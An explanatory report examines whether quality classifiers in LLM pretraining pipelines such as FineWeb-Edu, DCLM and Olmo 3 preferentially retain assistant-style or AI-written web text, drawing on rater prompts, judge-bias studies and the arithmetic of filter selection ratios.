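# Whether quality classifiers in pretraining pipelines preferentially retain assistant-style text

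## What is a quality classifier, and what would it mean for one to favour assistant-style text?

A quality classifier is a small machine-learning model that scores documents so that the developer of a language model can decide which of them to train on. A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that now runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its developer tunes it to act as an assistant afterwards. Most open pretraining corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive that has released periodic snapshots of the web since 2007. The archive holds a lot of useful writing, but also shopping-cart pages, keyword lists and garbled fragments, and it is too large to sort by hand. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used a classifier to score 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 hours of GPU time.

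Chatbots now write a noticeable part of the web. If quality classifiers score that writing, or writing that resembles it, above what people ordinarily publish, a filtered corpus will contain a larger share of it than the web does, and later models will learn from that corpus. Whether this happens depends on which kind of text one means and on how developers use the scores.

### From web crawl to pretraining corpus

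Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the whole recipe. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) start from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, dating from mid-2013 to December 2024. A program first extracts the readable text from each page's HTML. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text files, but they keep too many menus and too much boilerplate, and Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on them did worse than models trained on text from a dedicated extractor. For Olmo 3, extraction yields 252.6 billion documents.

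Heuristic filters, which are fixed rules that need no trained model, come next. Olmo 3's rules discard pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are too short or too long (this alone removes 40% of the pool), pages with too many symbols and too few letters, and pages that repeat themselves. Together those steps remove 76% of the documents. Further rules strip out boilerplate lines such as "read more..." and drop pages with too many suspect sentences. A language filter keeps only pages that a small classifier identifies as English. After all this, 38.7 billion documents remain, about 15% of the starting number.

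Developers designed these rules to catch an older kind of machine text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), whose filters many later pipelines copied, describes its target as machine-generated spam made mostly of keyword lists, boilerplate and strings of special characters. A chatbot's article on houseplants has normal length and punctuation and few repeated lines, so these rules probably wouldn't remove it.

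Deduplication then removes copies. In Olmo 3, exact matching cuts the pool from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies cuts it to 9.8 billion. A last pass deletes long passages that recur across pages. This removes 14% of the remaining text but few whole documents, leaving 9.7 billion.

The quality scores take effect only at this point, most simply through a threshold. FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset that Penedo and colleagues built, keeps pages that score at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, which reduces 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for training data usually known as DCLM, keeps the top-scoring 10% of documents. Olmo 3 uses weights instead. Its developers sort pages into 24 topics, rank the pages within each topic by score, discard the bottom 40%, and repeat the best ones up to about seven times.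 The final training mix contains 3.15 billion distinct web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start.

With weighting, a page that scores very high appears in the corpus several times, whereas a threshold would include it only once. However, a separate procedure sets each topic's share of Olmo 3's corpus, so a classifier that scores science above celebrity gossip cannot change the balance between those topics. A classifier that scores tutorials above personal blogs can still change the balance between those formats, because the developers divide the pool by topic and not by format.

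### Two families of classifier

*MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on compact language models, divides current quality classifiers into those that rely on a large language model and those that use fastText, a very fast classifier that works from words and short word sequences. For the present question, the source of the labels matters more. Some classifiers are trained to predict a language model's ratings. FineWeb-Edu's, for example, predicts the score Llama 3 would give a page for educational value. Others are trained to separate a chosen set of positive examples from ordinary web pages. DCLM's classifier uses chatbot answers and popular Reddit explanations as its positive examples, and Olmo 3's classifier follows DCLM's approach.

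In either case, the labels define "quality". *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) studied the positive-set method and concluded that its scores track similarity of style or subject more than any general notion of quality. This is a reason to take the worry about assistant-style text seriously, but it does not yet show which style the classifiers favour.

### Assistant-style text, AI-written text and chat transcripts

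Assistant-style text reads like a chatbot's answer. It is fluent and explanatory, and it is organised in steps or lists. Here is an invented example: "A dripping tap usually means a worn washer. First, turn off the water. Next, unscrew the handle and lift out the valve. Finally, fit a new washer of the same size." A plumber could have written this for his website in 2008, so text can be assistant-style without any AI involvement.

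AI-written text is text that a language model generated or substantially edited, whatever its style. It may look nothing like a chatbot answer. For example, if a guesthouse owner asks for a fake customer review, a model might write, "Stopped here on the way to Leeds. Shower took ages to warm up, dog on the stairs wouldn't shift. Breakfast made up for it."

A chat transcript is a record of turns between a user and a chatbot, such as an exchange someone posts online about why their bread failed to rise. Transcripts make up a small part of AI-written text, and they are unusual because a person wrote some of the turns. A result about transcripts may not apply to articles that a model wrote and a website published under a human byline, which are far more common.

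The web contained plenty of assistant-style text before chatbots existed. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into 24 formats, one of which, "Tutorial", covers recipes, do-it-yourself instructions, WikiHow pages and Khan Academy courses. It compares a Common Crawl corpus before and after filtering with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. Both filters raised the share of tutorials, question-and-answer forums and encyclopaedia-like articles. The pages came from DCLM's pool, which stops at the end of 2022, so people wrote nearly all of them. The experiment therefore shows a preference for formats that chatbot answers resemble, but provides almost no evidence about whether the classifiers favour machine-written text. The DCLM classifier also kept far more comment sections and creative writing than the FineWeb-Edu classifier did, so the preference is not purely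 for tidy exposition.

### The selection ratio

A little arithmetic connects a classifier's preference to the make-up of a corpus. Take N pages, of which a share p is AI-written. Let the filter keep a fraction a of the AI-written pages and a fraction h of the human ones. These fractions are the pass rates, and the selection ratio is

r = a / h.

The filter keeps Npa AI-written pages and N(1 − p)h human ones, so the AI-written share afterwards is

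p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)h).

Dividing top and bottom by h gives

p′ = pr / (pr + 1 − p).

Filtering raises the share if r is above 1 and lowers it if r is below 1. The same formula works for assistant-style text, with p as the share of pages in that style.

Suppose 10% of pages are AI-written and the filter keeps them at twice the rate of human-written pages (r = 2). Out of 1,000 pages, 100 are AI-written and 900 are human-written. If the filter keeps 20% of the AI-written pages and 10% of the human-written ones, 20 AI-written and 90 human-written pages remain, so the AI-written share rises to 20/110, or about 18%. Pass rates of 2% and 1% would give the same share in a corpus one-tenth the size, because the share depends on the ratio of the pass rates, not their absolute values.

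These are realistic values for p. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or revised. At that level, an r of 2 would raise the share to 39%. They also estimate that the share of such pages has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, which implies about 11% at the start of 2025, just after the last snapshot in Olmo 3. The share in Olmo 3's whole pool must be well below that, because most of its snapshots predate chatbots.

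The formula has an equivalent form that is sometimes handier:

p′ / (1 − p′) = r × p / (1 − p).

A filter with ratio r multiplies the odds that a page is AI-written by r. The ratios of successive filters therefore multiply, provided one measures each ratio on the pages that reach that filter. If the heuristic rules had a ratio of 1.5 and the classifier a ratio of 2, the pipeline would have a ratio of 3 and would raise the AI-written share of pages from 10% to 25%. Someone who compared only the raw crawl with the finished corpus would be wrong to credit the whole increase to the classifier.

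When a developer weights pages, as in Olmo 3, the average number of copies per page replaces the pass rate. If AI-written pages are longer or shorter than human ones, they will make up a different share of the training tokens than of the pages.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"Quality classifiers favour chatbot text" can mean at least three things. The style claim is that a classifier rewards assistant-style text, whoever wrote it. The authorship claim is that AI-written pages pass the filter more often than comparable human-written pages. The share claim is that AI-written text makes up a larger proportion of the filtered corpus than of the original crawl. The published evidence is much stronger for the style claim than for the share claim, but people often argue as if the style claim implied the share claim.

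Testing the style claim means changing a text's style while keeping its content as constant as possible. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) did this by having a language model rewrite web pages as encyclopaedia entries, and their scores rose. Even a sound result like this can leave the authorship claim open, because much human text is in assistant style and much AI-written text is not.

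Testing the authorship claim requires running human and machine texts of the same kind through the same filter. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) makes roughly this comparison by passing human and model-written comments through a series of steps that approximate pretraining filters. Comparing average scores is not enough, because a threshold keeps only the highest-scoring texts. Two groups of texts can have the same average score but very different pass rates if one group's scores are more spread out.

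The word "comparable" also matters because AI-written text is unevenly spread across sites. Visokay and colleagues found that it was most common on the least-linked sites (27.5% of pages, against 11.6% on the most central ones) and rarer on .edu and .gov addresses than on .com. If classifiers give low scores to the kinds of sites where AI-written text is most common, the authorship claim can be true while the share claim is false.

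| Kind of page | Human pages | AI-written pages | Human pass rate | AI-written pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational | 1,900 | 100 | 40% | 60% |
| Commercial | 5,600 | 2,400 | 4% | 6% |

Within each kind of page, AI-written pages pass the filter at 1.5 times the rate of human-written ones. But across the whole pool, the filter keeps 984 human-written pages and 204 AI-written ones, so the AI-written share falls from 25% to 17%. The formula should use the ratio of the AI pass rate to the human pass rate for the whole pool, which is about 0.6. Experiments on matched texts can't determine this ratio unless we also know which pages the pool contains.

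Testing the share claim therefore requires measuring the share directly, before and after filtering, on the same snapshots. The study by Visokay and colleagues shows what the measurement before filtering involves. They sampled 5.1 million pages, ran AI detectors over them, and corrected the results for each detector's errors, which varied with language, text length and type of site. This correction matters even more after filtering. If a detector tends to mistake polished human exposition for machine text, and the classifier selects polished exposition, the flagged share will rise after filtering even if the true share has not changed.

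The age of the data also limits the evidence. DCLM's pool ends before 2023, when chatbots had written very little of the web, so the corpus that Li and colleagues released cannot contain much AI-written text, whatever its classifier favours. A 2026 snapshot would contain much more of it for the same classifier to filter.

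## How does the FineWeb-Edu classifier score a page, and does its rater favour model-written text?

FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from the scores that a large language model, the rater, gave to a sample of pages. The classifier could have learned to favour chatbot text if the rater's instructions reward qualities that chatbot answers usually have, or if the rater favours model-written text regardless of its instructions. Anyone can check the first possibility by reading the instructions, which are public. Testing the second requires experiments on how language models judge text. Many such experiments now exist, but few resemble the rater's task.

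### From Llama's ratings to a filter

Penedo and colleagues randomly sampled FineWeb pages from a single Common Crawl snapshot of early 2024. The sample had 460,000 pages according to their paper, but 500,000 according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a longer web report from the same team. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored each page from 0 to 5 for educational value.

The team tried several prompts and raters before choosing this set-up. An additive scale, on which the model scores each point separately and adds them up, worked better than a single overall grade. Mixtral-8x22B gave scores similar to Llama's, and the smaller Mixtral-8x7B gave higher ones. The team also tried averaging the scores of all three models as a "jury", but according to the dataset's Hugging Face page, this led to a worse training set than Llama's scores alone.

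Llama 3 is far too slow to read 15 trillion tokens, so the team trained a small model to predict its scores. This model has two parts. The first is Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an existing embedding model with 110 million parameters, which turns a text into a list of numbers, x. The second is a regression head, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers:

score = w · x + b.

Training adjusted only the weights w and the constant b, using about 450,000 of Llama's ratings. The embedding model stayed frozen, so the head can only use distinctions that the embedding already makes. For example, it can learn to score rambling forum posts differently from tidy explanations of the same facts only if the two kinds of text get consistently different embeddings.

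The embedding model accepts at most 512 tokens, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note, and the published code cuts off the rest of the page. The limit is roughly 400 words, so a long article passes or fails on its opening. That probably favours text that begins with a direct answer, as chatbot text usually does, over an essay that takes a page to reach its subject.

The classifier gives each page a decimal score, such as 2.7, which the team rounded to a whole number before applying the threshold of 3. Pages therefore needed a raw score of about 2.5 to be kept, and the lowest raw score shown for a kept document on the dataset's page is 2.52. This threshold removed 92% of the dataset and left 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion. Thresholds above 3 improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but significantly worsened results on HellaSwag and PIQA,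 two tests of everyday common sense.

The developers report an F1 score of 82% at the threshold of 3. F1 combines precision (the share of passing pages that are educational) with recall (the share of educational pages that pass). A page counts as educational here if Llama rated it 3 or higher, because the developers treated Llama's ratings as the ground truth. The 82% seems to be an average over educational and non-educational pages, and non-educational pages are much easier to classify correctly. The model card, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, gives results on 46,867 held-out pages, which imply a precision of 76%, a recall of 62% and an F1 of about 68% for the educational pages alone.

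An F1 score measured against Llama's ratings can't reveal a bias in those ratings. If Llama overrated chatbot text, a classifier that copied the mistake would get a higher F1 than one that corrected it.

The table also shows that Llama gave 57% of the held-out pages a 1, 22% a 2, and only 9% a 3 or higher. For most pages with any chance of getting into the corpus, inclusion depends on whether they get a 2 or a 3.

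### What the prompt rewards

The prompt, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz reprint in full, asks whether an extract from a web page would be useful for teaching at primary and grade-school level. The developers chose this level to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers. Llama must justify its score in up to 100 words and then state the total. Some criteria concern what a page contains, and others how it is written.

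| Point | Content | Manner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even alongside advertising | No requirement |
| 2 | Some material pertinent to education, possibly superficial or mixed with other things | No requirement; the page may be disorganised and incoherent |
| 3 | Key concepts from school curricula, possibly incomplete or with some extraneous material | Coherent; perhaps like a textbook introduction or a basic tutorial |
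| 4 | Substantial material for grade school or below, such as exercises with solutions, and little that is irrelevant | Clear and consistent style; focused; perhaps like a textbook chapter |
| 5 | Thorough insight, with nothing non-educational or too complex | Detailed reasoning in an easy style |

The third point is the first that depends on how a page is written, and a page needs it to enter FineWeb-Edu. The description of the second point explicitly includes disorganised and incoherent writing. Two pages with the same facts could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one is better organised.

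Consider an invented chatbot answer to a child's question about autumn leaves:

"Leaves look green because they contain chlorophyll, a pigment that helps plants turn sunlight into food. In autumn the days get shorter, and many trees stop making chlorophyll. The green fades, and yellow pigments that were in the leaf all along become visible. To see this for yourself: 1. Collect a green leaf and a yellow leaf from the same tree. 2. Hold each one up to a bright window. 3. Draw what you see and label the colours."

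On a plain reading of the prompt, this passage earns the first two points for its topic and the third for coherently introducing a concept that schools teach, in the form of a small tutorial. The fourth point is arguable because the passage is at the right level and includes an activity, but it is short and the prompt requires substantial content. It is unlikely to earn the fifth.

Suppose a parent writes on a forum: "so my daughter asked about the leaves and apparently the yellow is in there the WHOLE time?? the green just packs up when the days get short. anyway ours are all in the gutter now." This post contains the same central fact, but it might earn one or two points and probably no more.

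A chatbot answer can still easily score low because of its content. The instructions for fixing a dripping tap in the previous section are as well organised as the passage about leaves, but plumbing is rarely a primary school subject. A clear explanation of mortgage law would have the same problem, and a polished hotel description might score zero.

Penedo and colleagues saw the effect of these content criteria when they compared the topics of 50,000 pages each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The filter had strongly favoured education, history, culture and politics, and had cut back business, finance, law, entertainment and travel. Even well-written chatbot product copy and travel listings fall under the topics it cut back.

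The prompt therefore gives assistant-style text an advantage over messier text on the same school subject, but it gives a chatbot's article on home insurance no such advantage over a person's rough notes on photosynthesis.

### Do language models favour model-written text?

The literature on language models as judges describes both self-preference, where a model favours its own output or that of closely related models, and a general preference for model-written text. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, after the crawl that supplied the pages it rated, so the AI-written pages in the sample must have come from other models. The general preference is therefore the main concern here.

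In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this preference directly. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models wrote their own versions, and the same models then chose between the human and model-written versions. The prompts asked which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy, rather than which text was better. Each pair appeared in both orders. Human research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each version.

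| Item | GPT-4's text: models chose it | GPT-4's text: people chose it | GPT-3.5's text: models chose it | GPT-3.5's text: people chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The product result is stronger evidence of bias than the results for papers and films, because people tended to prefer the human-written product versions. For papers and films, people also tended to choose GPT-4's versions, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. The human baseline is also small, with only 13 assistants in all and about six for each kind of item.

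The first version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), is more relevant here because it tested Llama-3-70B, the model that rated pages for FineWeb-Edu. Llama chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time with one writing prompt and 79% with another, and GPT-4's abstracts 82% of the time. It chose GPT-3.5's text much less often, 54% to 64% of the time.

These figures may understate Llama's preference. On products, it picked the description shown first 83% of the time. When every pair appears in both orders, a model that always picked the first option would score 50%, so a strong bias towards the first option pulls the result towards 50%.

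*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the 2025 data to test whether each model favoured its own writing. The data cover every pairing of five models as writers and the same five as choosers. Żatuchin estimated how attractive each writer's text was to all the choosers, and how inclined each chooser was to pick model-written text from any writer. He then checked whether models chose their own text more often than those two effects predict. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, and the analysis would very probably have detected a true difference of 5 points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he declares that the question bears on his business, but the calculation uses public counts.

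This shared preference is a bigger problem for a web filter than self-preference would be. A Llama-based rater that favoured only Llama's prose would affect a small part of the web, but a preference for chatbot prose in general could favour text from ChatGPT and every similar system. It would also make Mixtral's similar ratings less reassuring, since both raters could be making the same mistake.

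Other studies do find self-preference, to varying degrees. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and on average each put its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared each judge's preferences with human labels and unrelated judges, and found some self-preference in most pairings of a judge with a related writer model. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found small effects. Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. Yang and colleagues, whose work Żatuchin summarises, tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own output and nine favoured the alternative.

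These studies all compare models with other models, so they can't show whether a judge prefers machine text to human text, but they do suggest what causes self-preference. Żatuchin's review describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. It also reports Wataoka and colleagues' finding that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each next word. Chatbots choose likely words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity, but so does a good deal of conventional human prose. If low perplexity is the main cause, the bias is largely a preference for a style, and some human authors will benefit too.

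The evidence on perplexity is not settled. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was associated with longer outputs and with a judge's ability to recognise its own text, and less clearly with perplexity.

### From choosing between two texts to rating one

Llama scored FineWeb pages one at a time rather than comparing them in pairs, and there are reasons to expect less bias toward model-written text when pages are scored this way.

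One of them is arithmetical. If a rater judged the model-written version of every page to be a fifth of a point better than the human version, it would pick the model-written version every time it had to choose between the two. If it instead scored each version in whole points, the model-written version would score a point higher on only about one page in five, because on the rest both versions would round to the same score.

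However, few pages reach a 3, so even this small shift could matter. If a fifth of the pages that Llama rated 2 moved up to 3, the share scoring 3 or more would rise from 9.3% to 13.7%. The filter would then keep AI-written pages about 1.5 times as often as otherwise identical human pages. The real ratio would be lower if most pages rated 2 are closer to a 1 than to a 3, which seems likely given how quickly the number of pages falls as the score rises. An 89% win rate in pairwise choices is therefore compatible with either a substantial or a slight effect on the filter.

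Pombal and colleagues had judges pick the better of two answers, give one answer an overall score, or give a separate verdict on each criterion. Their benchmark used instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas, so they knew which answers had failed. Self-preference appeared in all three formats but was significantly more severe when judges compared two answers. The FineWeb-Edu prompt resembles the other two formats because it presents a single page and describes each point separately.

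The same study also tested 12 models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that doctors wrote. Some judges inflated their own scores considerably, with one small Gemma model giving itself nearly 11 extra points out of 100. The two Llama 4 judges showed no self-preference, wrongly passing their own answers less often than those of unrelated models. That is mildly reassuring about Llama, although these models are later than the FineWeb-Edu rater and the experiment included no human-written answers. Self-preference was also stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy, which is less reassuring because the FineWeb-Edu prompt asks about clarity and coherence at the threshold for keeping a page.

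Research on automated essay marking comes closer to the task, because markers score one text at a time and students write some of the texts. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama and Qwen markers gave lower scores to essays with informal language or non-native phrasing, but gave most mathematics answers near-perfect scores with or without these features. Judging the educational value of a web page is more like marking an essay than checking a sum, so Llama would probably penalise the forum post about leaves for its style, perhaps by more than the prompt requires.

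*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that model-written essays scored at least as well as students' essays. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 study with a similar result for essays by GPT models. The exam study's explanation, which doesn't assume a biased marker, is that marking schemes describe properties of a text that language models are good at producing.

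That explanation fits FineWeb-Edu's prompt, which lists coherence and a clear, consistent style among its criteria. A rater that scores a well-organised chatbot answer higher may simply be following instructions. The same pages end up in the corpus whether the preference comes from the prompt or the rater, but the source matters to anyone who wants to fix the problem. A new prompt could remove the stated criteria but might not remove a preference the rater already has.

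None of these experiments tested how Llama-3-70B rates matched human-written and AI-written web pages with the FineWeb-Edu prompt. Such a test would take little compute and would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty about the rater.

### How human ratings compare

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared a language model's ratings with people's. They gave 100 documents and the same additive prompt to master's students from a language processing course, and three students rated each document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly later version of the FineWeb-Edu rater. The researchers conclude that many of the classifier's faults come from the ratings used to train it.

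The gap is large, given that a single point decides whether a page stays. But it can't be used to estimate how much Llama overrates the web in general, because the documents were far from a random sample. The researchers picked documents whose classifier scores changed most when a language model rewrote them, where style is most likely to mislead. They then chose among these so that the language model's scores were spread evenly over the scale.

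This even spread could produce a gap by itself. About a third of such a sample scores 4 or 5, whereas Llama gave scores that high to only 2% of the held-out pages on the model card. If ratings contain random errors, many very high scores will be too high by chance, and any second rater will tend to score those pages lower. Very low scores have the opposite problem. But the average rating on the web is about 1.3, well below the middle of the scale, so the errors in an evenly spread sample would lean towards overrating.

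A rater can score pages too high without favouring any kind of text. If Llama gave every page 0.77 points too many, the order of the pages would stay the same, and the developers could correct for it with a higher threshold. The composition of the corpus changes only if Llama overrates some kinds of text more than others. Detecting that would require comparing the gap for human-written pages with the gap for AI-written ones, but the researchers report a single average.

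### From the rater to the classifier

Even if Llama overrated chatbot text, this would affect FineWeb-Edu only if the small classifier learned to do the same, and people wrote most of the pages it was trained on. Estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply that about 11% of pages were AI-written at the start of 2025, and the rated pages are nearly a year older. Some AI-written text was surely among them, since Hugging Face had already seen a rise in phrases typical of ChatGPT in the latest crawls. If the share was 5%, a model had written or revised 22,500 of the 450,000 training pages. Because the regression head is so simple, that might be enough for it to learn a consistent difference between AI and human text, if the embedding captures one.

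But the classifier could acquire the preference even if its training data contained no AI-written text. Human pages also vary in how fluent, formal and orderly they are. If Llama rates human pages slightly higher for these qualities, the head will learn to do the same, and will apply the same bonus to chatbot-written articles. This only requires Llama's preference to be for style, and the findings on style and perplexity suggest that it largely is.

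Other parts of any bias in the rater would probably not carry over to the classifier. The head is unlikely to learn a preference for cues that appear only in machine-written text if its training pages contain hardly any such text. It also can't reproduce a judgement that depends on anything after the first 512 tokens. And developers train embedding models mainly to give similar numbers to texts on similar subjects, so the numbers may not capture fine differences in wording at all.

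The Hugging Face model card warns that biases in the rater could affect the classifier, and that the classifier may rely too heavily on academic-looking content at the higher scores. The classifier is evidently somewhat sensitive to style, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that pages scored higher after a model rewrote them as encyclopaedia entries. That result doesn't show whether the classifier learned this from the prompt's coherence requirement or from Llama's own stylistic bias.

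## What does a classifier learn when its good examples are chatbot answers?

People wrote nearly all the pages used to train FineWeb-Edu's classifier, so it could pick up a preference for chatbot prose only through the rater's scores. The DCLM classifier could learn that preference directly from its examples, because half of the documents its developers labelled "high quality" came from an instruction dataset written mostly by GPT-4. A classifier trained this way will almost certainly favour some features of assistant-style text, but it is harder to say which features, how strongly, and whether they distinguish a chatbot from a person who explains things well.

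### The DCLM training set

Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 400,000 documents, half positive and half negative. They sampled 100,000 of the positive examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The other 100,000 came from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example joined a question to its top-voted answer, or to the longest of the top answers if there was a tie. The team used only threads with at least three comments and a top answer that scored 5 or more.

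The negative examples were a random sample of web pages that had already passed heuristic filters, so they included plenty of competent writing, such as news reports and company pages. On the classifier's model card, DataComp-LM puts "high-quality" and "low-quality" in quotation marks and explains that the first means OpenHermes and ELI5 and the second means Common Crawl. The classifier outputs the probability that a page belongs to the first group, and DataComp-LM kept the top-scoring 10% of pages.

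The two halves of the positive set have different authors but a similar form, a request followed by a direct answer. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the set as dominated by instruction and question-and-answer text rather than prose from encyclopaedias or books. This shared form is the most obvious thing for the classifier to learn, which supports the style claim.

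The training set also links authorship to the label. About a quarter of the 400,000 documents came from a language model, and all of those were positive examples. The negatives came from crawls that end before 2023, so they contained hardly any chatbot text. Any pattern of wording found in GPT-4's output but not in the older web is therefore evidence for the "high quality" label.

The human-written half of the positive set only partly offsets this effect. Suppose that "it's important to note" appears in 4% of OpenHermes answers, 0.4% of ELI5 answers and 0.2% of web pages (the figures are invented). If the positive set were OpenHermes alone, the phrase would be 20 times as common among positives as among negatives. With an equal number of ELI5 answers mixed in, it would appear in 2.2% of positives, which is still 11 times the rate for web pages.

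### Why the developers chose these examples

Li and colleagues chose the positive set by its effect on benchmark scores. For each candidate set, they trained a classifier, kept the 10% of pages it scored highest, and trained a language model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens from those pages. The Core score in the table averages 22 tasks, and the Extended score averages 53. Both are scaled so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%.

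| Positive set | Core | MMLU | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |

The last row approximates the positive set that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The new mix beat it by 3.5 points on Core. In a separate experiment in the same paper, the Core score without a classifier was 38.3, higher than with any of the three conventional sets. If the two experiments are comparable, as their matching results for the OpenHermes and ELI5 filter suggest, filtering for resemblance to Wikipedia was worse than using no classifier.

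The MMLU scores in this table are all close to guessing, so they are weak evidence on their own. But when the team trained with a higher learning rate, the classifier raised MMLU from 25.5% to 38.3%, which is unlikely to be noise. Loosening the threshold lowered the Core score, to 39.8 when the team kept the top 15% of pages and 38.7 when it kept the top 20%.

These results explain why other developers copied the recipe, but they don't show that the selected pages are better in general. Many of the benchmarks consist of questions and answers, so a filter that selects question-and-answer text could raise scores partly by giving the model practice with that format. Li and colleagues also compared the classifiers with human judgements of quality and found that the judgements were of limited use for identifying good training data.

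### From words to a score

fastText represents each word on a page, and each pair of neighbouring words, by a vector (a list of numbers) that it learns during training. To score a page, it averages the vectors v₁ to vₙ and computes a weighted sum of the result, using learned weights w:

z = w · (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n.

It then converts z to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Because the first step is linear, multiplying each vector by the weights before averaging gives the same result. Each word or pair then has a single fixed number, its contribution, and z is the average contribution over the page. Here is an invented page with four features, before and after a change to its closing phrase.

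| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "this means" | +3 | +3 |
| "for example" | +2 | +2 |
| "yesterday" | −1 | −1 |
| Closing phrase | −2 ("stay tuned") | +2 ("in summary") |
| Average (z) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability (p) | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The page's probability has risen by 20 percentage points, although its facts are the same. A single phrase has far less effect on a real page. A page of 500 words has 999 features (500 words and 499 pairs), so moving one of them from −2 to +2 raises the average by only 0.004. Raising it by a full point, as in the example, would require changing a quarter of the features by that much. Adding "in summary" to an essay therefore barely raises its probability, but chatbot-like wording throughout could raise it a lot.

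Because fastText averages over the whole page, a chatbot-like opening can't by itself give a long page a high score. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, by contrast, uses only the first 512 tokens. fastText also uses no word order beyond neighbouring words, so it can't detect whether an argument is coherent. A clear explanation would get practically the same score with its paragraphs shuffled.

Adding word pairs to single words made a modest difference, raising the Core score from 40.0 to 41.0 but lowering the Extended score from 22.1 to 21.4. Pairs matter for this question because they include pieces of stock phrases, such as "important to" and "for example", whose separate words are common in all kinds of text.

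A classifier that takes more context into account can do better. *Fasttext vs BERT*, an experiment from the open language-model project Marin, compared a fastText model with BERT, a neural network that reads each word in context. Both used MMLU questions as positives and DCLM web pages as negatives. Training on the top 20% of pages by BERT score generally gave the best results, and beat training on the top 20% by fastText score. The experiment doesn't show whether BERT relied less on style.

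### News at the bottom, noise at the top

Reading the pages that a classifier ranks highest and lowest can show what it has learned. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* with a classifier they trained with DCLM's recipe, using OpenHermes and ELI5 as positives and RefinedWeb pages as negatives.

The documents given a 0% probability of being high quality included many well-formed texts, particularly those resembling news articles. One example, from the very bottom of the ranking, is a round-up of companies' donations during the Covid-19 pandemic. It reports that a cosmetics company gave $50,000 to a World Health Organization fund and that a fashion label turned its New York office into a donation centre for medical supplies.

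Surprisingly, many of the documents with a 100% probability, including the one ranked first, were noisy or nonsensical scripts rather than model answers to questions. Seo and colleagues checked their code and concluded that the classifier did behave this way.

They suggest two explanations but tested neither. News is common in web crawls but nearly absent from OpenHermes and ELI5, so the classifier may have learned to treat it as a sign of low quality. OpenHermes also contains a lot of code and mathematics, which are rarer on the web. A model that uses only words and word pairs could learn to favor symbols without being able to tell working code from gibberish.

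Both explanations fit the way fastText works, but the evidence is limited. Seo and colleagues print one example from each end of the ranking, do not count how often each kind of text occurs, and were arguing for a rival filter. Their main language experiments use Dolma, which is 13% code, whereas DCLM applies its classifier to web pages after rules have removed those with too many symbols. The strangest documents at the top may therefore be rarer in DCLM's own pool. The top-ranked documents also matter less to a corpus than those near the threshold, where a small change in score decides whether a page stays.

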